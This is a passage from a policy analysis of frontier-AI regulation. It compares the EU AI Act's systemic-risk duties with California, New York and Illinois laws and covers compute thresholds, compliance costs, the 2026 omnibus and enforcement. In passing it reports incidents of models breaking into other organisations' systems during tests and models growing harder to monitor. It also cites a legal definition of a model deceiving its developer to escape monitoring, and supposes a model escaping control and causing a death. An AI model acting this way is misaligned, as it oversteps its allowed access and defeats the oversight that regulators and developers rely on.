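| Checks on compliance | The developer reviews its framework at least yearly; the AI Office supervises | The authority could require audits | An independent auditor every year |
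| Who decides on release | The developer, within its own risk criteria | The authority could restrict deployment | The developer; CAISI could only recommend changes |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, fundamental rights | Mainly existential risk | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, AI that speeds up its own development |

The blueprint proposes weaker controls on model releases than OpenAI did in 2023. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The European Commission does not approve models in advance either, but Stan notes that it can restrict a model's access to the market.

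The blueprint is stricter than the Code in other ways. It calls for an outside audit every year, while the Code has companies review their own frameworks. OpenAI also wants independent assessors to examine powerful models that companies use only internally, which would help close the gap in the Act that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

Anthropic's proposals also overlap with European law. In September 2026 Amodei asked for third-party evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) replied in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had made much of this law in August 2025. This somewhat overstates what the EU did. CSIS explains that the Act requires evaluation but lets companies do it themselves. Only the voluntary Code adds outside evaluators, and a company can do without them if its model is similar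 to one already considered safe or if it can't find suitable experts.

The biggest difference in scope is that the Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which OpenAI's proposals for frontier models do not. The two still overlap enough that scope is a weak reason to oppose this layer of the AI Act.

### How many models each threshold covers

California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and apply their fullest duties only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. CSIS reports that as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold therefore covered around 18 known models, up from perhaps two or three when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. Bertuzzi reported in April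 that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold in the following months.

These counts are probably too low, especially for the largest training runs, because many developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate training compute. Neither Anthropic nor Google has a model in Epoch AI's group above 10^26, which may reflect missing data more than smaller training runs. A regulator has better information because developers have to report their training compute.

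Counting companies measures the AI Act's breadth better than counting models, because one developer may release several models a year. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models covered in 2025. All three developers are among the leading laboratories that OpenAI wants frontier rules to cover.

But the group will grow if the threshold stays where it is. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. With the chips in the earlier example, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly €14 million at an assumed price of €2 an hour, which a well-funded startup can afford.

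Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would only postpone the problem, by about 20 months if the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples every year. Any fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary models, so how often regulators update it matters more than where they first set it.

Some international proposals are broader than the AI Act. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22, a tenth of the Act's lower threshold. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The treaty would ban training such a model, which falls below the Act's systemic-risk threshold. The AI companies have not asked for this treaty,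 so it doesn't make their position inconsistent. But it shows that a regime concerned only with catastrophe may have to cover many models if it aims to stop progress and not just to inspect the leading ones.

### The case for compute thresholds

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross it, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. By contrast, nobody knows exactly what a new model will be able to do until it exists. A compute threshold therefore gives a regulator time to prepare and tells the company early which duties to expect.

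Compute is also hard to fake. A developer can make a model look weak by testing it carelessly, but a large training run requires thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues rely on this to make their treaty verifiable between countries that don't trust each other. An international inspectorate would probably need to measure compute for the same reason, so it is awkward for supporters of an inspectorate to reject compute thresholds in principle.

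A compute threshold also spares small developers the cost of working out whether the law applies to them. A university group that trains a model for €100,000 can easily tell that its training run used far less than 10^25 FLOP. If coverage depended on test results instead, the group might have to pay for dangerous-capability tests to show that it was exempt.

### Where compute misleads

Training compute was never more than a rough proxy for what a model can do, and several developments have made it rougher.

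Better training methods and data let developers get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed fell to a third every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that once took 10^25 FLOP with only 3.7 × 10^23. The Act defines the systemic-risk category by reference to the most advanced models, so a model three years behind the frontier doesn't belong in it. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen remains just as dangerous when better models appear, unless defences have improved in the meantime. The definition can therefore exempt a model from systemic-risk duties even though the danger it poses has not fallen.

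Reasoning at run time weakens the link further. Many models now work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more time. If a user lets a model produce 100 times as many tokens, the compute used to answer rises about a hundredfold while training compute stays the same. Samwald and colleagues address this by asking signatories to consider the computing resources available when people use a model, but this applies only to companies whose models are already in the systemic-risk category.

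Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, creates the clearest gap. The European Commission does not count the compute that went into training the larger model. It does count the compute used to generate private training data, at about two operations per parameter per token. A worked example shows how little difference this makes:

- A developer trains a large model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP.
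- The large model writes 1 trillion tokens of private training text, which takes 1 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The developer trains a small model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The small model's total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold, although it learned from a model trained with six times the threshold. Counting the large model's training in full would also have a drawback, because it would put every small model distilled from a frontier model in the systemic-risk category. An earlier version of New York's law explicitly covered distilled models. CSIS thinks legislators dropped that provision because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful.

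### Thresholds based on capability or the developer

An alternative is to regulate capability directly. Lehane asked in September 2026 for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". Such rules would cover a small but capable model and leave out a large but unremarkable one. But testers would have to evaluate a model before anyone knew whether the rules applied to it, and the result would depend on which tests they chose and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. Companies would also want to know their duties before spending hundreds of millions on training.

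The AI Act already uses both compute and capability. The legal test is capability, and compute creates a presumption that a model meets it. Compute therefore determines which developers have to test their models, and the Code uses the results to place each model in a capability tier, which decides the safeguards it needs. The capability test would be stronger if the Commission published benchmarks for systemic risk, but the internal note from early 2026 gave the criteria a low priority.

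Other legislators consider the developer's finances. California and New York use a revenue test, which protects startups, while a bill in Michigan uses spending. According to CSIS, the Michigan bill would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute if their developer had spent more than $100 million on compute for its models over the previous year.

The table applies three tests to five invented models, with costs based on the same chips and a price of $2 an hour.

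| Invented model | EU: 10^25 FLOP | California and New York: 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Michigan bill: $5 million on the model and $100 million in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company's best model, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same company's distilled model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Only if designated | Not covered | Covered |
| A new company's first model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue yet | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
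| A large company's unremarkable model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered unless the company rebuts the presumption | Not covered | Covered |
| A small company's efficient model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $20 million spent in a year | Only if designated | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the revenue test, a new company could train one of the largest models in the world with investors' money and avoid the fullest duties until it had customers. The spending test corrects this and also covers distilled models, but it includes many of a big company's harmless models too. None of the tests automatically covers an efficient model from a small company. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, saying that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Among these laws, the EU's power to designate models best addresses that problem, provided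 the AI Office learns about such models in time.

### Objections to the systemic-risk duties alone

If the AI Act contained only its duties on systemic-risk models, several objections to it would remain, but complaints about hiring software, chatbot labels and paperwork for small models would no longer apply. Nor would the charge that the law burdens developers far from the frontier, at least while training a covered model costs tens of millions of euros.

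The threshold would still be out of date. A company can reasonably ask the Commission to raise it, add a revenue test or make exceptions easier to obtain. But officials can change the threshold without new legislation, and a company that objected only to the threshold would have little reason to fight the duties themselves.

The list of risks would also remain wider than a regime focused on catastrophe needs. A developer could accept tests for biological weapons and loss of control but object to assessing large-scale manipulation or threats to fundamental rights, which are harder to measure and which countries disagree about more. This is the strongest version of the argument that the systemic-risk duties are too broad, but it would justify removing only some of them.

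Uncertainty is a problem even for a company that agrees with every aim of the law. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act does not resolve the uncertainty about systemic risk but turns it into a flexible, uncertain legal category. The Code repeatedly calls for "appropriate" measures and "state-of-the-art" methods, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Some of this will become clearer as the AI Office uses its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, thinks they already reveal something of what it expects. OpenAI's blueprint, which calls on companies to implement "appropriate safeguards", is no more precise. Any law about a technology that changes this fast, including one that follows an international treaty, will have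 to leave some terms open.

A company could accept the whole safety chapter and still argue that oversight should come from an international inspectorate rather than the AI Office. It would have to make that argument without claiming that Europe regulates too many kinds of AI.

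## What compliance costs and who bears it

A company can accept the aims of the AI Act and still object that complying costs too much. The duties on high-risk systems will apply to thousands of firms, some of them tiny, while those on systemic-risk models apply to a few very rich ones. The best-known cost estimates are for high-risk systems, but people often quote them as the cost of the whole Act.

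### The cost of a high-risk system

The main estimate comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone (CEPS, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, 2021). The researchers listed the tasks that five planned requirements would create, used standard tables from Germany's statistical office to find how long such tasks take, and priced that time. They assumed an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop.

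| Requirement | Estimated cost per product |
|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost, but only for a company that does none of this already. Most developers test their products for accuracy anyway, and they get quicker with practice. Allowing for both, the researchers expected the cost to be about 36% lower by 2025, or roughly €18,700 per product.

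A company that makes high-risk systems also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The researchers estimate that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. They left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which probably makes the estimates too low for small firms without in-house lawyers.

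### The €31 billion dispute

A much larger figure soon received more attention than these. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller 2021) said the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Benjamin Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF in Washington, which technology companies help to fund.

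CEPS objected that the Center had taken its numbers from the Commission's study and misused them. CEPS thought the Center had probably multiplied the 17% by a high forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025, which would have been about €182 billion, to get €31 billion. But the Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. Counting only those systems reduces the €31 billion to €3.1 billion, and subtracting the 36% leaves about €2 billion, so these two assumptions account for a fifteenfold difference.

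Mueller defended the larger figure by explaining that it included quality management systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff answered that counting these systems would be "misleading", because most companies making AI systems already had them. That is plausible for a manufacturer of medical devices but less so for a startup selling hiring software. Mueller also said the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk.

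He was right about that, and nobody knew what fraction of AI systems would be high-risk. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out that the study itself described the true proportion as unknown. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a later exercise in which experts could not settle how to classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. If 30% of systems were high-risk, the €2 billion would become €6 billion, still far below €31 billion.

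The Center's figure for small companies holds up better. Mueller's press release for the Center, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a typical small or mid-sized enterprise that "deploys" a high-risk system. CEPS thought this was the top estimate for a new quality management system plus a year's maintenance. A firm that builds a high-risk system and starts from nothing could pay that much, but it would not be typical, and a firm that only uses someone else's system doesn't need a quality management system.

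Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called the Center's estimate "flawed", but the number remained in use. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites sources from as late as September 2025, still had it in the headline. The piece also cites a newer figure from the German AI Association of €300,000 a year, about two-thirds of it for certification.

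### The cost of a frontier model

The legislators added the rules on general-purpose models after the 2021 study, so none of these figures covers them. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted binding rules, estimated their cost during the negotiations in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It based the estimate on the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version under discussion.

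It assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months, at San Francisco salaries, to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and would need a third more time for every tenfold increase in compute. It added a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management, and the cost of outside evaluators, based on interviews and prices in other regulated industries.

| Training compute | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Total with documentation | Share of investment in the model |
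|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The percentages understate the burden of compliance because the investment includes buying all the chips, which a developer will use again for later models. At the 10^25 threshold, The Future Society put the investment at €234 million. Renting the same computing power would cost roughly €14 million at the price assumed earlier for the threshold. The compliance cost is 7% of that rent, although the rent leaves out salaries and failed experiments. The fairest percentage lies between 7% and the percentage based on the full investment.

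The euro amounts may also be too low for the law that now applies. The Code of Practice includes several measures that The Future Society did not price, such as protecting model weights against insiders and giving outside evaluators free access. Security alone could cost more than everything in the table, though a company whose main asset is its model weights would pay for much of it anyway to prevent theft. If the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be about €14 million for a model in the bottom row, or 0.7% of the investment.

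### A small firm and a frontier developer

Suppose a firm with an annual budget of €2 million sells one hiring tool, and a frontier developer with a budget of €5 billion releases three new models a year. The next table uses the highest figures from the two studies.

| | Small firm | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| First year | €431,000 (22% of budget) | €4.2 million (0.08%) |
| Each later year | €101,000 (5%) | €4.2 million (0.08%) |
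| A more favourable case for the small firm, a less favourable one for the developer | €29,000 if it already has a quality management system (1.5%) | €42 million if the true cost is ten times higher (0.8%) |

The developer spends ten times as much as the small firm in the first year, but the small firm spends a share of its budget more than 250 times larger. If the developer also sold a hiring tool, the €431,000 cost would be less than 0.01% of its budget. The developer could spread that cost over far more customers, so the small firm would have to raise its price by more or accept a lower profit.

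This supports the worry about small rivals only for the high-risk rules. The direct cost of the systemic-risk duties is too small to explain why a frontier developer would oppose them. The developer may have more reason to worry about fines, disclosing its plans to officials, or releasing a model late.

Delay could easily be the largest of these costs. Suppose the developer earns €2.5 billion a year in the EU and a new model would raise that by 20%. Releasing the model there three months late would cost it €125 million in sales, about 30 times its annual compliance bill in the example.

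### What happened after the GDPR

Voss complained that before adopting the GDPR, the Commission had estimated what businesses would save by dealing with one law instead of many, but not what the GDPR would cost them. Economists have since measured some of the effects, which were mostly bad for small companies.

In a 2021 study, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investment in EU and American technology firms before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The number of deals in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to the United States, and the average deal also shrank. But if some investors moved their money from the EU to the United States, this comparison would overstate Europe's loss, because it would also count the American gain.

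Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied 4.1 million apps that were in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half. They argued that losing new apps mattered more than their small audiences suggest, because nobody can tell in advance which app will become a hit. The study's weakness is that the law affected the whole store at once, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes in 2018.

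The best evidence on market concentration comes from Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, who tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but not in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

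Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in 61 countries according to how much their industries sold to the EU. Exposure to the GDPR reduced profits by about 8% and sales by about 2%. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while large ones showed no significant effect.

These findings are a good reason to worry about the high-risk rules, which will also reach many small firms, impose costs that barely depend on sales, and give cautious buyers a reason to prefer a well-known supplier. For example, a hospital choosing between two diagnostic tools may pick the one from the company with more legal staff.

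Studies of the GDPR's costs are of limited use for estimating the cost of rules for frontier models, which hardly any small firm builds. The GDPR also restricted the use of a basic input, which the duties on these models mostly do not. In a 2024 paper, Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated from cloud-computing records that the GDPR raised the cost of data for the average EU firm by about 20%. Testing a finished model and reporting incidents don't make each further use of the model more expensive in the same way. None of these studies put a value on the privacy people gained, so they can't show whether the GDPR was worth its cost.

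### Products that arrived late

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for many AI products, and companies have often blamed EU laws, though usually not the AI Act.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | The same regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts |
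| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to open its devices to competitors |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI gave no detailed reason at launch |

When Meta withheld its image-processing Llama model from Europe in 2024, its specific concern was likewise the GDPR and training on Europeans' data. OpenAI at first also kept Sora out of Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act doesn't apply. All the releases in the table came before August 2025, when the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. A company might delay a product because it expects a law, but older laws on data and competition fit these cases better.

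A delay can also benefit users. Before Bard reached the EU, Google gave users more information and more control over their data, and the Irish regulator said so publicly. A company may also exaggerate the legal obstacle, either to pressure legislators or because the product was not ready in enough languages, and outsiders can rarely tell which. Still, the delays show that regulatory uncertainty can cost a frontier developer months of sales, a more serious expense than the paperwork.

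### The AI omnibus

The pressure to soften the AI Act came largely from European companies and governments. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no grace period and no pause. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause, and in November the French and German governments backed a delay to the high-risk rules.

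On 19 November 2025, less than five months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. The pause was part of the AI omnibus, the AI portion of a package of changes to EU digital laws. EU governments gave final approval in June 2026.

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, due in August 2026 | When standards are ready, or December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
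| High-risk AI in regulated products, due in August 2027 | When standards are ready, or August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking the output of existing systems, due in August 2026 | February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose and systemic-risk models | No delay | No delay |

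There was a practical case for postponing the high-risk requirements. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet them were late, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe as a key reason for the postponement. The standards bodies now expect to finish them at the end of 2026, months after the requirements would have applied. Governments were late too. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for enforcement. The deadline had been August 2025.

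The delay gave slower companies more than a year of extra time to comply, but did little for competitors that had prepared on time. People treated unfairly by a high-risk system will also wait longer for the Act's protection, though older anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Legislators also lightened some duties. Concessions for small companies, such as simpler documentation, now extend to "small mid-caps", companies with up to about 750 employees. The Commission claimed that this change would save at least €225 million a year, and that the whole digital package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The larger figure includes savings from changes to data and cybersecurity law, so it is not an estimate for the AI omnibus alone.

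The bans, by contrast, tightened the rules. Parliament and the member states added them after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real women and of children.

The omnibus didn't delay the rules for models, which matter most to frontier developers, although the signatories of the July 2025 letter had asked for a pause on those too. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, where the cost estimates are highest relative to a company's size. The developers that want international oversight therefore received no extra time for their most capable models, though some of them also sell high-risk systems and benefit from that postponement.

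### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's unit for evaluating frontier models had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to The Next Web. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had proposed 100 for the safety unit. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the unit with METR, a non-profit that employs about 30 people to study only the risks from AI agents.

Low pay makes it hard for the AI Office to hire more people. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 in the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute, and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. If all 36 people earned the AI Office's top salary, their combined pay would be about $3.9 million, enough to hire nine people at the top of the companies' range. It is also unclear where the Office will get the computing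 power for large evaluations.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found them less simple than the title suggested. He writes that supervision had been very cooperative before August, but that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready and required providers of systemic-risk models to answer additional questions.

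In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the questions the European Commission had sent to AI developers. The Commission asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Some developers did not receive the questions because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none.

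A company must answer such a request. If it doesn't, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company for not responding, even if it has broken no other rule. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which give it sources of information other than the developers.

The next questions concerned the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had then demanded more, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission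 also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. In early December a Commission spokesperson said that officials had "only sent requests for information" and were assessing the replies.

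So far, enforcement has mainly required frontier developers to spend time answering questions. Some campaigners want much stronger enforcement. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the EU's national leaders in the European Council to ensure that the AI Act is fully enforced, using every measure from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. That would shift some of the cost of the rules from the companies to the public, unless the EU charged developers for the inspections.

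## Whether separate rules conflict in practice

A frontier developer that sells in Europe and the United States already answers to the AI Office and to California. From January 2027 it will also answer to New York and Illinois. Companies and their lawyers call this a patchwork, but they use the word for anything from filing the same form twice to facing two laws that can't both be obeyed.

### Duplicates, differences and conflicts

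Each law permits some ways of running a company and forbids others. If two laws permit exactly the same things, a company can do the compliance work once and submit it to both regulators.

If the laws differ in detail, the company has to find a practice that both permit. This is easy when one rule is stricter. CSIS found that American frontier laws and bills generally make developers keep compliance records for the life of the model plus five years, while the AI Act requires ten years. A developer that keeps them for whichever period is longer complies with both.

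Two laws conflict only if no single practice satisfies both, for example if one requires a company to publish a document that the other requires it to keep secret. Even then, the company has to choose between markets only if it can't behave differently in each. It can, for example, label a chatbot for users in Paris and leave it unlabeled for users in Chicago. But a document published for Californians can also be read in Brussels, and a developer that stops training a model to comply with one law stops it for every market. Conflicts between rules on publication, security and development would therefore do the most damage.

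### Four sets of frontier duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, set the pattern for the American laws. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave New York's RAISE Act its final form. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. The table compares all three laws with the EU's systemic-risk duties, including the details that the Code of Practice adds.

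| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of systemic-risk models, presumed from 10^25 FLOP | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As California | As California |
| Published framework | Full version to the AI Office; public summary only where needed to reduce risk | Yes, with redactions | Yes, "in detail", with redactions | Yes, with redactions, from 2028 |
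| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As New York |
| Outside audit | No audit of compliance; outside tests of the model, with exceptions | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As New York |

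The three state laws are nearly identical. They define a catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They list the same ten topics for a developer's safety framework. All three normally require a company to summarize, every three months, the risks from models it uses internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from the same month, describes the same laws as an "emerging patchwork".

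Most of the remaining differences are easy for a developer to handle. Illinois requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which a developer can use everywhere. New York requires an ownership statement every two years, and Illinois requires one every year. The 72-hour reporting deadline matters more, and Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call it a "marked departure" from California's law. But a company that reports to all three states within 72 hours also meets California's deadline.

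The gap between the states and the EU is wider. CSIS found that they largely agree on how to govern a model but disagree on what to govern, since the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of incident. A developer that satisfies the EU has therefore done most, but not all, of what the states require. Under the state laws, a model causes a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, when it deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such a deception might not count in Europe, where the incident categories CSIS lists are deaths and injuries, disrupted infrastructure, serious security breaches, violated rights, and damage to property or the environment.

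Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that its model has escaped control and caused a death. If more lives are in imminent danger, the developer has until Tuesday morning to alert an appropriate American authority. New York and Illinois require a report by Thursday morning, the EU's AI Office within ten days and California within 15. The developer could meet these later deadlines by sending the same full report to all four on Wednesday evening, and the three states accept amended reports if the facts change. If the model had also seriously disrupted a power grid, the EU's two-day limit would make the report due by Wednesday morning.

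So none of the rows in the table contains a real conflict, though the states' redaction clauses could create one. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Complying with foreign law is not a permitted reason. If the EU ever forbade a developer to publish something that a state required, the developer would have to justify the redaction with one of the permitted reasons. Those are broad, so this is unlikely to cause much trouble.

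National security law could create a more serious conflict. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen. At the time, the AI Office could not compel a developer to open a model to its inspectors, but since August it can. If Washington issued such an order for a model on sale in Europe and the AI Office demanded access, the developer could not obey both, and it might have to leave the European market. Matching safety laws would not resolve this conflict, and an international inspectorate with foreign staff would face it too.

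### The case against a patchwork

Two laws can be expensive to follow even if they don't conflict. In July 2026, Lehane argued that a patchwork of state laws would be bad for safety because it would take up resources that developers could spend on safety, be hard for regulators to enforce, and make a national standard harder to reach.

The resource argument is strongest for the specialists who test models, because there are few of them. Under The Future Society's assumptions, evaluating a model trained with 10^26 FLOP takes about 27 person-months. If four regulators each demanded their own evaluation, the total would be 107 person-months. The extra 80 would occupy nearly seven specialists for a year, and a developer with three such models a year would need 20 more.

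None of the four regimes requires this today. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code does not require developers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. An analysis for the California Legislature states that SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. For now, the extra work falls mainly on lawyers and people who write reports. Lehane's concern for startups is also hard to apply to these three laws, since most of their duties do not apply to companies with revenue below $500 million.

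His worry about regulators is better founded. Several agencies may receive reports of the same incident and give different instructions, or each may assume that another is handling it. Even specialists confuse the rules. CSIS's careful comparison gives the usual deadline in Illinois as 15 days, but the statute sets it at 72 hours. Lehane adds that states should not run highly technical reviews or make what amount to national security decisions, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. That is a good reason not to build 50 state testing laboratories, but the three laws don't require any. They rely on developers' own assessments and, in Illinois, on private auditors.

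The argument about a future national standard is that lawmakers often add provisions to win votes, so each new state law may drift further from the last. Each version then acquires an agency, experienced lawyers and perhaps auditors who would lose work if a national standard replaced it. Lehane calls the drift "policy creep" and wants states to copy the same few elements: a safety framework with public risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits.

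Some complaints about fragmentation describe problems that a single worldwide rulebook could also cause. Latham & Watkins, for example, warns that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes.

### What several regulators can do

Separate laws can become more alike over time. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law. CSIS found that state bills tended to drop their most disputed provisions and grow more alike as they advanced.

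CSIS doubts that the states were simply copying Europe. The same companies, campaigners and academics took part in several debates at once. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Code and an expert report that informed SB 53. People can therefore carry ideas between jurisdictions without a treaty.

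Having several laws also lets governments learn from each other. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside assessments but dropped the idea. Illinois used California's law as a template, adopted New York's deadline, and added annual audits. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. Other states can adopt the requirement if the audits find problems, and only Illinois would have to repeal it if they become an expensive formality.

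The remaining advantage of several regulators is insurance. Suppose each of four regulators has a 40% chance of overlooking a warning that a developer has reported. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all four overlook it is 0.4^4, or about 3%. But all four depend heavily on the same developer. If it keeps the warning to itself in 20% of cases, the chance that no regulator acts is:

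0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4^4 ≈ 22%

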